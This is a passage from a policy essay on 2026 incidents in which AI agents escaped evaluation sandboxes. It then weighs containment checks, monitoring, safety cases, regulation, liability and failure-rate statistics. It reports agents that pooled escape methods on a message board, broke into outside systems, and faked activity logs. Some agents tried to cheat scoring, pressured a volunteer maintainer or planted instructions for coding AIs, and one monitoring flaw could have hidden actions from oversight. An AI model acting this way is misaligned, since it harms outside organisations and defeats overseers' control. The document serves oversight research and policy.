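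The barrier was more than theatre, because it forced the agents to find new flaws in commercial software, and most weaker agents would presumably have failed. The alarm is harder to defend, because an alarm reduces risk only if somebody acts on it. A monitoring tool detected the activity on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and responders traced it to agents that were using the package service to exchange messages and move around the network.

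Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the break-in, though. OpenAI interrupted the agents a week later, when it took the compromised service offline, but they were back on the internet within about a day of the evaluations resuming, using different flaws from the ones OpenAI had just closed. The decision to resume on 7 July may have mattered more than the advice in June. OpenAI had repaired the faults it knew about but left the agents connected to the same shared service, and it hadn't yet understood that they were pooling their discoveries.

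Some people at OpenAI knew enough to raise that concern. The internal team had seen the messages in late May, and the on-call staff in June. But OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or how much it mattered. It accepts that some early signals should have led to an earlier response.

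The staff who advised against stopping deserve some sympathy. A hacking test produces suspicious activity even when it is working normally, and if on-call staff halted every test that set off an alarm, the company would soon be unable to run any. To judge their advice fairly, we would need to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

By not acting on the warnings in May, OpenAI may also have made the model it had to contain in July more dangerous. It trained the model that led the attack while the message board and the unintended internet access existed. It later found that serious unauthorised communication and attempts to probe the surrounding systems both became more common over a training run that contributed to the model. Training had sometimes rewarded this behaviour because it helped agents complete their tasks.

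### Agents with the internet switched on

AISI ran its tests from 25 to 28 July. According to Scientific American, it did 122 runs across seven models with internet access, and the agents did not break out of AISI's sandboxes. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the intended scope of the test. AISI attributes 17 of these to Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran with its safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks disabled.

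In the most serious case, Mythos 5 created a GitHub account and tried to persuade an open-source project's volunteer maintainer to accept code that would help Mythos 5 with its task. The maintainer rejected the code. Other agents sent people malicious files or planted hidden instructions meant to manipulate AI coding systems. According to AISI's technical paper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the attempts failed and caused no known harm.

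AISI had not put a barrier between the agents and the internet, so this case can't be containment theatre. It still gives some idea of what a barrier is for, because agents with nothing to block them exceeded the test's scope in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). Two of the seven models accounted for all 10 runs. The models were attempting a difficult hacking task, so the rate can't be used to predict how often an office assistant would do something similar.

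Anthropic's first explanation was that a false statement about internet access had misled Claude. But AISI deliberately connected its agents to the internet, and Mythos 5 still acted against real people. If AISI also told the agents they were online, the false statement can't be the whole explanation. AISI is uncertain how far the model recognised that the people were real.

AISI contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it, much faster than OpenAI, which took more than a week to notice that its agents were back online. But the activity in the AISI incident was spread over four days, so some of it may have gone unnoticed for much longer than an hour.

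Anthropic identified its own Mythos 5 incident on 24 July, the day before AISI's runs began, and published it on 30 July, two days after the runs ended. Even a prompt public warning would have reached AISI only just before its runs began. Anthropic could have given that warning more easily if it had monitored its evaluations while they ran, instead of searching the records months later.

### Which check would have caught each failure?

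The easiest check is to try to reach an outside address from inside the environment before each run, and it would have caught Anthropic's problem. Anthropic lists careful validation of all internet connections among the steps that could have prevented the incidents, along with live monitoring and closer reading of the logs. The two firms would have had to repeat the test whenever either changed the settings, and agree on who was responsible for it, because a misunderstanding between them could persist if each assumed the other had checked.

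OpenAI's sandbox would have passed the same check. Its agents had no direct connection, and the company had tested and validated the sandbox. To find the weakness, testers would have had to attack the services that the agents could use, with roughly the agents' skill and persistence. Even then, they might have missed flaws that the software's makers had never found. OpenAI had a better chance of stopping the agents by acting on the evidence that they were already getting out.

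Limiting what the agents shared would also have helped. Suppose 1,200 agents are working separately and each has an independent 0.1% chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 70% (1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰). If the agents can't communicate, an average of 1.2 get out. If the first to succeed can tell all the others, the average rises to about 840 (0.70 × 1,200).

The probability of a first escape is the same in both situations, so a test that measured only this probability would miss most of the difference. The figure of 840 assumes that every agent would use what it read, and in July some refused. But even if far fewer agents used it, that would be a serious problem for a barrier whose designers assumed each agent worked alone.

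Sharing mattered in AISI's test too, because some agents left behind accounts and materials that later ones could reuse. A connection test would not have helped, since AISI wanted the agents to be connected. A list of approved addresses could have limited the agents to the sites they needed, or a person could have approved any message to an outsider. Either would have made the test less realistic, and a tester can't remove all the risk and still learn what a model would do on the open internet.

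| Check | Anthropic | OpenAI | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the connection before the run | Would have found the fault | Would have found nothing wrong | Not relevant |
| Acting on alarms | No alarm warned staff during the runs | Could have limited or prevented the break-in | Could have shortened the incident if an alarm had sounded early |
| Limiting shared access | Not relevant, as each agent worked alone | Would have made a mass escape much less likely | Would have stopped agents from reusing what others left behind |

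### Would the safeguards on released products have worked?

Both developers replied that their customers have protections these tests lacked. Anthropic said in July that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour. It tested that claim and reported in September that the filters against cyberattacks on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked all three incidents it had studied in depth. The automatic check in Claude Code would have blocked two of the three.

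OpenAI said that a model's tendency to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym can be more than 100 times lower when the model runs with the instructions and software of the released product. The system that reviews risky actions in OpenAI's programming agent would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI tested. The company's current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

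These claims are relevant to anyone deciding whether to use a released product, and ordinary customers probably do face less danger than the tests suggest. The claims are weaker evidence that the companies could contain a similar incident. OpenAI's filters would have flagged ExploitGym itself as dangerous, because the test consists of hacking. Blocking all hacking doesn't show that a filter can tell an authorised attack from an unauthorised one. Users with special access to a model's full hacking abilities need that distinction, and they presumably work with some of those filters relaxed.

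The monitoring results also benefit from hindsight. OpenAI says it used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitor's ability to spot this kind of behaviour, and the monitor then did well on the same incident. A fairer test would use incidents that its designers had never seen. A reasoning monitor at Anthropic missed the Mythos 5 incident, and the next case may also get past a monitor in a new way.

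A day's warning would have helped only if someone had stopped the agents, and OpenAI had two weeks' warning from the alert of 27 June. A hundredfold reduction also doesn't guarantee safety when many agents are running. If half of 1,200 agents would otherwise have attacked outside systems, such a reduction would still leave about six, and one could be enough if it could share its method with the rest.

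The developers had switched these protections off to measure what the models could do. They will need to switch them off again, so the test environment itself must prevent harm.

### What has changed, and who has tested it

OpenAI removed the package service from the affected research environment and now requires stronger sandboxes for high-risk work, with two independent layers of network limits. It also extended its monitoring to all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. These must now run with a system that reads the models' reasoning.

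The most relevant change is that staff on call who receive a severe alert are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, staff let a run continue because they saw no need to stop it, but under the new rule, doubt is a reason to stop. The rule still depends on people following it when a pause is expensive, and OpenAI is building a system to shut down evaluations if nobody responds.

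OpenAI also paused some training of its latest models and delayed its largest planned training run while it strengthened its defences. Pausing is expensive, so it is better evidence that the company took the problem seriously than a new response plan would be, but it does not show whether the new defences work.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. Anthropic says it has since strengthened its test environments, expanded its monitoring and set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. It has also added a test in which a hacking exercise is misconfigured and has no solution within its scope. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude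 Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A barrier that relied on the newer models to avoid such actions would still fail often. Anthropic is cautious about the comparison because the models correctly identified the scenario as a simulation.

Outsiders have examined what happened more closely than the repairs. On 25 July Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency", including releasing details about the attack (ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*). OpenAI published its technical report a month later, having hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings.

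Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying how the agents had behaved. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they report that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, and that within four hours agents had found a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task. The agents then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the cheat, partly by attempting to tamper with logs, according to Greenblatt's summary (2026).

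OpenAI set the period that the investigators covered, 7 to 13 July. That period fell between the June alert and the 19 July alert, so it leaves out most of the decisions that outsiders would want to question. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. This supports their findings about the agents, but readers learn little from it about why OpenAI's staff let the agents continue, which the company is reviewing itself.

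METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader, covering all four incidents. It gives METR access to transcripts from outside the incident periods and to employees who are allowed to share confidential information. The investigation was initially to last eight weeks, with an option to extend it.

METR has published other work on Anthropic that readers could mistake for a test of the repairs. Its October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was "relatively lightweight", in the reviewers' words, and was based solely on Anthropic's own document. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A longer METR report in November covered how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its research. That report is separate from the investigation of the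 hacking incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

No outsider appears to have published a test of either company's new barriers. Such a test could begin with the fault that went unnoticed for six months. An inspector would arrive unannounced, choose an evaluation about to start and check its connection. At OpenAI, the inspector would also set off a realistic alarm and time how long staff took to stop the run.

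## What would it take to assure outcomes instead of procedures?

A government that wants to keep AI agents out of other people's computers could write three kinds of rule. It could prescribe a step, such as checking before every run whether the test environment can reach an outside address. It could require a management process, in which the developer works out how an agent might escape, writes a plan to prevent it and reviews the plan each year. Or it could require a result, such as that the developer's agents don't break into anything, and leave the method to the developer.

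An inspector can easily check whether a company took a prescribed step, but it has to be the right step. A connection test would have caught Anthropic's fault but missed OpenAI's. A management process, which SB 53 and ISO 42001 largely require, suits dangers that the company understands better than the government does. But a company can follow the process faithfully and its agents may still escape. A rule about results addresses the harm directly, provided somebody can measure it. Cary Coglianese, an American law professor, argues in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017) that the popularity of such rules rests more on theory than on evidence.

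A Senate bill proposed after the July incidents would impose a duty of care and federal assessments. OpenAI asked for testing standards, audits and incident reports, and Anthropic's chief executive wanted evaluators inside the companies. The newsletter AI Central complains that none of these proposals addresses the engineering that failed: how to design a sandbox, manage flaws in infrastructure or run tests of dangerous capabilities.

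That description seems fair, but engineering rules go out of date. In August, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) listed the repairs OpenAI was making to its research environments. Legislators could have required those repairs then, but on 20 September a model in training still reached the internet, through a mistake in the settings of the domain name system (DNS), which computers use to look up addresses. A rule that no agent may reach the internet would have covered both escapes. Most of the proposals require neither specific engineering measures nor that result.

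### Six parts and one example

To hold a developer to a result, a regulator needs a named harm, a count of incidents and near misses, a measure of exposure, a baseline, an independent check of the data, and a consequence for missing the target. OpenAI has suggested a usable definition of the harm for an agent's unauthorised access to outside systems. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wants developers to notify the affected parties when a model gets past another organisation's security controls without authorisation and materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential information (*The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

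| Part | For unauthorised access by an agent | What existed in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Named harm | Getting past another organisation's security and reading, changing or destroying something there | OpenAI's proposed wording |
| Count | Break-ins, and attempts that failed | Companies' own records, and reports to California in a few cases |
| Exposure | Runs in which an agent could have reached outside systems | A figure from Anthropic's own search, but no common unit |
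| Baseline | The rate for similar runs in an earlier period | Nothing agreed |
| Independent check | Outsiders choose runs and read the original records | Researchers from METR at Anthropic, and narrower reviews at OpenAI |
| Consequence | A fine, or a halt until the cause is fixed | Voluntary halts, and fines for breaking a company's own framework |

The definition clearly covers the break-in at Hugging Face. It excludes the agent that tried to talk a volunteer into accepting its code during AISI's tests, because the volunteer refused. The malicious package that Mythos 5 published is harder to classify, since 15 outside systems installed it themselves. A regulator would need to decide such cases in advance. It would also have to define "materially", because under SB 53 the developer is the first to judge whether a risk has materially increased.

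Failed attempts should be counted too. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi wants OpenAI to treat an attempt as an incident even if a safeguard prevented it or the model gave up for strategic reasons. Near misses are probably more common than break-ins, so they can reveal a change sooner. But a company that looks harder will find more of them, so a regulator that punished near misses would discourage companies from looking.

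A developer can also look safer by dividing its incidents by a larger number of runs. In July Anthropic found break-ins in six of the 141,006 runs it searched, or about 4.3 per 100,000. Dividing the same six runs by the 481 million transcripts it searched later would have given a rate about 3,400 times lower, but most of those transcripts presumably came from work in which a break-in was very unlikely. A regulator could prevent this by counting only runs in which the agent had tools and some possible route to the outside, and by reporting hacking tests separately from ordinary work.

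People disagree about the baseline because they disagree about whose risk it is. The security researcher Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, thinks training should go ahead only if the developer can guarantee that it won't interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses. On this view, the baseline is zero, however hard that is for the developer to achieve. Thezvi would accept some interference if OpenAI could easily pay for the damage and did. Either rule is workable. A baseline that allowed more break-ins as models became more capable would defeat the purpose, because a break-in is no less harmful to the victim when the model is more advanced.

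The independent check and the consequence depend on each other. Let $F_r$ be the penalty for an incident that a developer reports, $F_h$ the penalty for one that it hides, and *q* the chance that a hidden incident comes out. A developer that cared only about money would report when

$$F_r < qF_h$$

If a reported break-in cost $1 million and hidden ones came out 20% of the time, the penalty for hiding one would have to exceed $5 million. If inspectors raised the chance of discovery to 50%, a penalty over $2 million would be enough. Victims can't be relied on to discover break-ins, since the first two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed that its models had broken in.

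### Safety cases

Counting break-ins works only after some have happened. A safety case tries to justify confidence beforehand, with a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries have long used them. A safety case for a training run might look like this.

| Element | Example |
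|---|---|
| Claim | No agent will gain unauthorised access to an outside system during this run |
| Argument | Agents can't reach the internet, and if one did, staff would stop it before it broke into anything |
| Evidence | Connection tests, attempts by other models to escape, timed responses to alarms |
| What would defeat the claim | An open route, a planted escape that monitoring missed, or an agent that could switch the monitoring off |

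The last row distinguishes a safety case from a list of precautions because it specifies in advance what would prove the developer wrong. The September escape at OpenAI shows why that matters. The model had reached the internet, so the containment half of such an argument was false. The detection half held up better. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

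Two layers of protection can make a claim much stronger. If an agent has a 5% chance of getting out during a run, and staff fail to stop 10% of escapes in time, the chance of a break-in is at most 0.5%. But the 10% has to be the failure rate for agents that have escaped, and those may be the agents best able to defeat monitoring. In July, OpenAI's agents faked parts of their activity logs. A developer that tested its alarms only on agents that are bad at evading them would underestimate this failure rate.

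On 28 September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

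According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for a Chinese financial news site, the proposal requires someone from another team to look for flaws in the case, estimate the risk independently and write a dissent, to which the training team must reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. If a new discovery, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, the company must begin a prepared plan to pause all the affected training. Auditors must have enough access to check that the case is valid.

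The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model inside or outside the company. Thezvi calls the list far ahead of current practice if OpenAI carries it out, but worries about the approach of enumerating dangers. A safety case based on a list of known dangers provides little evidence about dangers missing from the list.

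In September 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. The Nimrod Review (2009), an official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case had missed the danger of fuel reaching a very hot pipe, which probably caused the fire. About 40% of the hazards it did list were still marked as open. The people involved assumed that the aeroplane was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and the work became a paperwork exercise. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and focus them on risk, and he suggested calling them risk cases.

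OpenAI's dissent report and vetoes address the assumption that a system is safe, but the Nimrod also had an independent adviser, so such checks don't guarantee safety. Whether they work depends on whether dissenters are willing to object when a colleague's training run is expensive to delay. Outsiders can't judge this from the number of vetoes, because a company that never used one might have careful teams or timid reviewers. Similarly, a user who approves 93% of an agent's actions might be checking each one or approving them without looking. A better test would be to put a serious known error into a safety case and see whether the reviewers find it.

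OpenAI has gone beyond proposing safety cases. In November it said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced them and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that every research task in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved case. A central system called Control Room can stop a task's output within 35 seconds. For frontier research, all requests to the models are also blocked if Control Room itself fails, which is the right default. By 1 December OpenAI was also proposing that companies prove their safeguards adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set capability threshold, but it didn't say how this would be enforced.

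### Testing a control by using it

Airports can cheaply test whether their X-ray screeners are paying attention. Software adds the image of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray of an ordinary bag and records whether the screener spots it. Undercover testers can check the whole checkpoint by trying to carry banned items through. In 2015, American testers reportedly succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts, at checkpoints where passengers were following the required procedure of taking off their shoes.

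Anthropic ran a drill of this kind when it planted dangerous commands among Claude Code's permission prompts. For unauthorised access, a developer could plant a fake escape in an agent's activity and time the response. If monitoring flags 95% of planted escapes and staff stop the run in time after 80% of the alerts, the safeguard works in 76% of cases (0.95 × 0.80), but a developer that tested only the monitor would report 95%. The staff's success rate matters at least as much as the monitor's, because in June 2026 OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm and staff let the run continue. The drill should also include suspicious but harmless events, because a monitor that flagged everything would catch every planted escape.

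OpenAI has so far mostly tested its monitoring by replaying incidents it already knew about, such as the July break-in. In an earlier replay of past misbehaviour, OpenAI found that its safeguards caught considerably more than before and that everything they missed was low severity. Replays benefit from hindsight, and they leave out the staff who might decide to wait during a real incident.

OpenAI's containment tests are more demanding. Teams of its strongest models constantly try to reach the live internet, escape the sandbox or contact agents they should be isolated from. These tests measure directly whether containment holds, and the attackers improve as OpenAI's models do. But OpenAI runs the tests and reports on them itself, and the attacking models may share the company's blind spots.

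METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers found several flaws that OpenAI had missed, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting the safeguards in use. The two organisations had not verified the patches, and they published only a broad summary of a 61-page report.

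A proof drill tests records instead of alarms. In The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* (2026), the technology manager Kostakis Bouzoukas proposes that an organisation regularly reconstruct one real case within a set time, in a form that an outsider can follow. For an agent's run, the file would have to show:

- what the agent received, did and produced, with times and any human edits
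- which version of the model was running, with its instructions, its settings and the approval for any important change
- which information shaped the result, and where it came from
- who was responsible, what they checked and what changed afterwards

Bouzoukas suggests starting with a 72-hour limit for some kinds of work and setting the limit according to the risk. He treats failure as a sign that a control needs repair and retesting, not as proof of wrongdoing. The drill requires few resources and would expose a company whose policies describe records that nobody keeps.

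This kind of drill can't show that the result was good, since a company could have a perfect record of a break-in. The examiner should choose the case at random, because a company will pick a tidy one. Anthropic's experience suggests including runs in which nobody suspects a problem. No law appears to require AI developers to hold either kind of drill.

### Doing well only on the test

Volkswagen passed an outcome test for years. American regulators limited how much nitrogen oxide its diesel cars could emit and let the company decide how to meet the limit. Its engineers wrote software that detected the laboratory test, partly by checking that the steering wheel wasn't moving, and switched the emission controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap by fitting measuring equipment to cars and driving them on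 the road.

Coglianese counts this among the limits of performance-based rules. In AI, the regulator could face it even with an honest developer, because the model may recognise the test. The remedy is to count unauthorised access in ordinary runs, using records that the developer can't alter, much as a car can be tested on the road instead of in the laboratory.

Some claims can't be checked that way. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) accept that watching a model's behaviour is often enough to measure bias or to show that the model can do something. But they argue that it can't rule out a hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during a test leaves the same record as a model without one.

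Suppose that, before testing, there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. Let *m* be the chance that such a model would pass the test, and assume that a model without one always passes. After a pass, the chance that it has a hidden objective is

$$\frac{0.1m}{0.1m + 0.9}$$

If the test would catch four out of five such models (*m* = 0.2), a pass lowers the chance to about 2%. If the model can always hide (*m* = 1), the chance stays at 10% however many tests the developer adds. The argument therefore depends on how well models can hide. Seth and Sankarapu say they would revise their view if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives from behaviour alone.

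They examined 21 laws, frameworks and other instruments from several parts of the world, and concluded that SB 53 in particular relies on evidence that independent checkers can't currently obtain. This conclusion depends partly on judgement, and they had checked only four of the 21 against the primary text. They want developers to let outsiders examine a model's internal workings. In one study they cite, a simple detector that does this caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. That is impressive, but if one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, a detector that caught 95% of them would raise 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones in every 100,000 answers. They concede that these methods aren't ready to close this gap in evidence alone.

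A developer can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the claim. For example, instead of proving that agents aren't inclined to break into outside systems, it can argue that they couldn't get out if they tried, and testers can try to disprove this. Seth and Sankarapu reply that such an argument works only as long as the barrier does, and that laws often concern the model itself. Their objection is hard to answer for agents that need the internet to do their work.

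### Private regulators with public targets

The licensed verifiers that Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose would act as regulators. Developers would have to buy the services of one, and each regulator would write its own detailed rules for its clients. The government would decide only what results those clients had to achieve for the regulator to keep its licence. In the example here, it might set a maximum rate of unauthorised access for all of a regulator's clients together. One regulator might then require two layers of network limits while another required constant attacks by other models, and competition would favour the better method.

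Legislators wouldn't need to know how to build a sandbox, and private regulators could change their rules in weeks and pay enough to hire people who understand the systems. But the developer would choose and pay its regulator, the arrangement that led Gujarat's auditors to report pollution just below the limit. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to notice bad results, which it can do only if it gets the incident figures from someone other than the regulator and its clients. Without those figures, competition would favour the regulator that scrutinised developers least.

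Parts of this system existed by December 2026. According to Lehane, California's SB 813 sets up a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks. It was one of four bills that OpenAI endorsed in September, after opposing some of them earlier. Newsom signed two of the four within a day or so, and AI Central calls the result the first state framework for independent AI auditing. But approving assessors is only half of the Hadfield and Clark scheme. The other half is a limit on harm, and no government appears to have set a numerical one for frontier developers.

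Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to form their own standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to thezvi. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed a body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). A body set up by the developers can write useful standards, but the developers would be choosing who oversees them.

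A blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, would have the government direct examinations, with private examiners allowed to assist. The government could also ask a court to block the development or use of a system. This would be slower than a market and would need officials with skills that governments find hard to hire, but it would give somebody other than a paying client the power to stop a dangerous run.

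### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's, but they have carried out the promise differently.

| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Size and length | Six researchers | Apollo Research has six people for four months, and Transluce has six weeks |
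| Scope | Models, safety practices, incidents and risk management | An agreed set of questions for each assessor |
| Internal systems | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams can use | Selected models, data and records, but not the staff's internal messages |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Apollo needs to involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone not pre-approved |
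| Publication | Anthropic has no veto and may ask for removals in narrow categories | OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information |

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting, describes the terms at Anthropic. Under those terms, METR may also say publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal.

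OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will examine whether training rewarded models for working covertly against their developers, and whether monitoring would detect it. METR, which had asked to analyse internal incidents, will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. But thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies, so a gap between policy and practice could go unnoticed.

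Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access". Tomek Korbak, formerly the company's technical contact for the outside evaluators of the Hugging Face attack, calls that promise an overstatement that OpenAI now wants to retract quietly. OpenAI had recently fired him and two other safety employees, so he isn't neutral, but the published terms support him. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI says that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

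Anthropic's arrangements have weak points too. It had earlier named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for this work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

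METR doesn't have that problem, but it has only six people there. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory, and that in large security audits the parts nobody reached are "sampling error dressed up as assurance". He is right that they can't read everything, but they don't need to if they can choose runs at random, as the engineers in Gujarat chose sites. A small sample is still weak evidence about rare harms. The bigger danger is that they spend their time on whatever the company sends them.

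Evaluators can provide the independent check in an outcome-based scheme, but they can't impose the consequences. Bogen told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools, including mandatory repairs and a clear division of responsibilities. Anthropic and OpenAI could each end their arrangements with evaluators without breaking a law. The FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI supports, would require embedded evaluators, but Congress hasn't passed it.

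### Making harm expensive

Liability imposes a consequence for harm without requiring a regulator to set a target. If a developer has to pay for every break-in its agents commit, it has a reason to prevent break-ins by whatever method is cheapest, even one no legislator has thought of. This should work fairly well when the damage is moderate and the victim knows who caused it.

Liability gives a developer too little reason to prevent damage that exceeds what it can pay. Suppose a training run has a 0.1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm, and the developer could pay at most $50 billion before going bankrupt. The expected harm is $500 million, but the developer's expected bill is only $50 million. A $100 million safeguard that removed the risk would prevent five times its cost in expected harm, but the company would spend more on it than it expected to save. This is why thezvi tolerates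 some interference only where OpenAI can pay for the damage.

Compulsory insurance can close part of the gap. American nuclear operators have to insure each reactor and share the cost of a larger accident at any plant, up to a legal limit, so each has a reason to care how the others behave. An insurer can also charge more for a dangerous practice, or inspect it before renewing the policy. To set prices, an AI insurer would need to count incidents and exposure, so it would collect the figures that AI regulation lacks.

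Insurers set prices from past claims, though, and a new kind of AI accident has none. They usually protect themselves by spreading risk over many customers whose accidents are unrelated, but one flaw in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims in the same week. Some insurers have chosen not to cover AI, and since January 2026 American insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general business liability policies. A safety requirement that relied on insurance would first have to ensure that insurers were willing to sell it.

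Courts may hold companies responsible for outcomes sooner. Florida's attorney general has asked for an emergency order to halt ChatGPT's development until third parties have approved its safeguards, and California is already suing. In Europe, a revised product liability directive covers software, including AI, sold after 9 December 2026. People can claim under it for injury, damaged property or lost personal data without proving that the maker was careless. Companies can't claim under it, so it would not have helped Hugging Face.

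## How can safety be measured when the worst harms are rare?

Insurers and regulators need to know how often AI accidents happen, but for the worst accidents they have to estimate this from very few cases or none. A record without accidents provides some information, but less than most people expect.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose an agent has the same probability *p* of causing a serious failure in every run, and the runs are independent. The chance that *n* runs in a row go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, by the usual 95% standard, is the one at which such a record would occur only 5% of the time:

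$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, a developer who sees no failures in 1,000 runs can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3 in 1,000. To claim a rate below one in a million, the developer needs about 3 million runs with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one failure. These rates are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower.

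Few developers could collect that much evidence before it went out of date. Anthropic reports that the runs in which Claude broke into outside systems each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Three million runs of 10 hours, with 10,000 going at once, would take 125 days. By then the developer might have a new model and would have to restart much of the count.

The same arithmetic means that a short test can expose a very dangerous system, though it can hardly ever show that a system is safe enough to trust with lives. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. It crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average rate for human drivers. At that rate, a system has a 95% chance of crashing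 at least once in its first 1,000 miles.

### Six runs in 141,006

In Anthropic's first review, six of 141,006 runs involved break-ins, a rate of 4.3 per 100,000. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 1.6 to 9.3 per 100,000. They weren't independent, so even this wide range probably understates the uncertainty.

Four of the six runs came from the same evaluation and hit the same organisation. Counting incidents instead of runs gives three in 141,006, or 2.1 per 100,000, with an interval from about 0.4 to 6.2. The incident count is better for estimating how often a new organisation will suffer a break-in, while the run count might be better for studying the model's conduct.

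Even three overstates the number of independent events, because all the incidents came from evaluations that one partner had built and required the same mistake about internet access. Another million runs in those environments would give Anthropic little information about how often the next partner will make a mistake of its own.

The fourth incident, which the first search missed, brought the total to seven runs. The other transcripts that the search missed also belong in the denominator, so the corrected rate could be higher or lower than 4.3 per 100,000. That rate comes from a particular mix of models and tasks from the first half of 2026. Anthropic has since changed both its models and its test environments, so the old rate is a poor forecast for next year.

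### Detecting the effect of a rule

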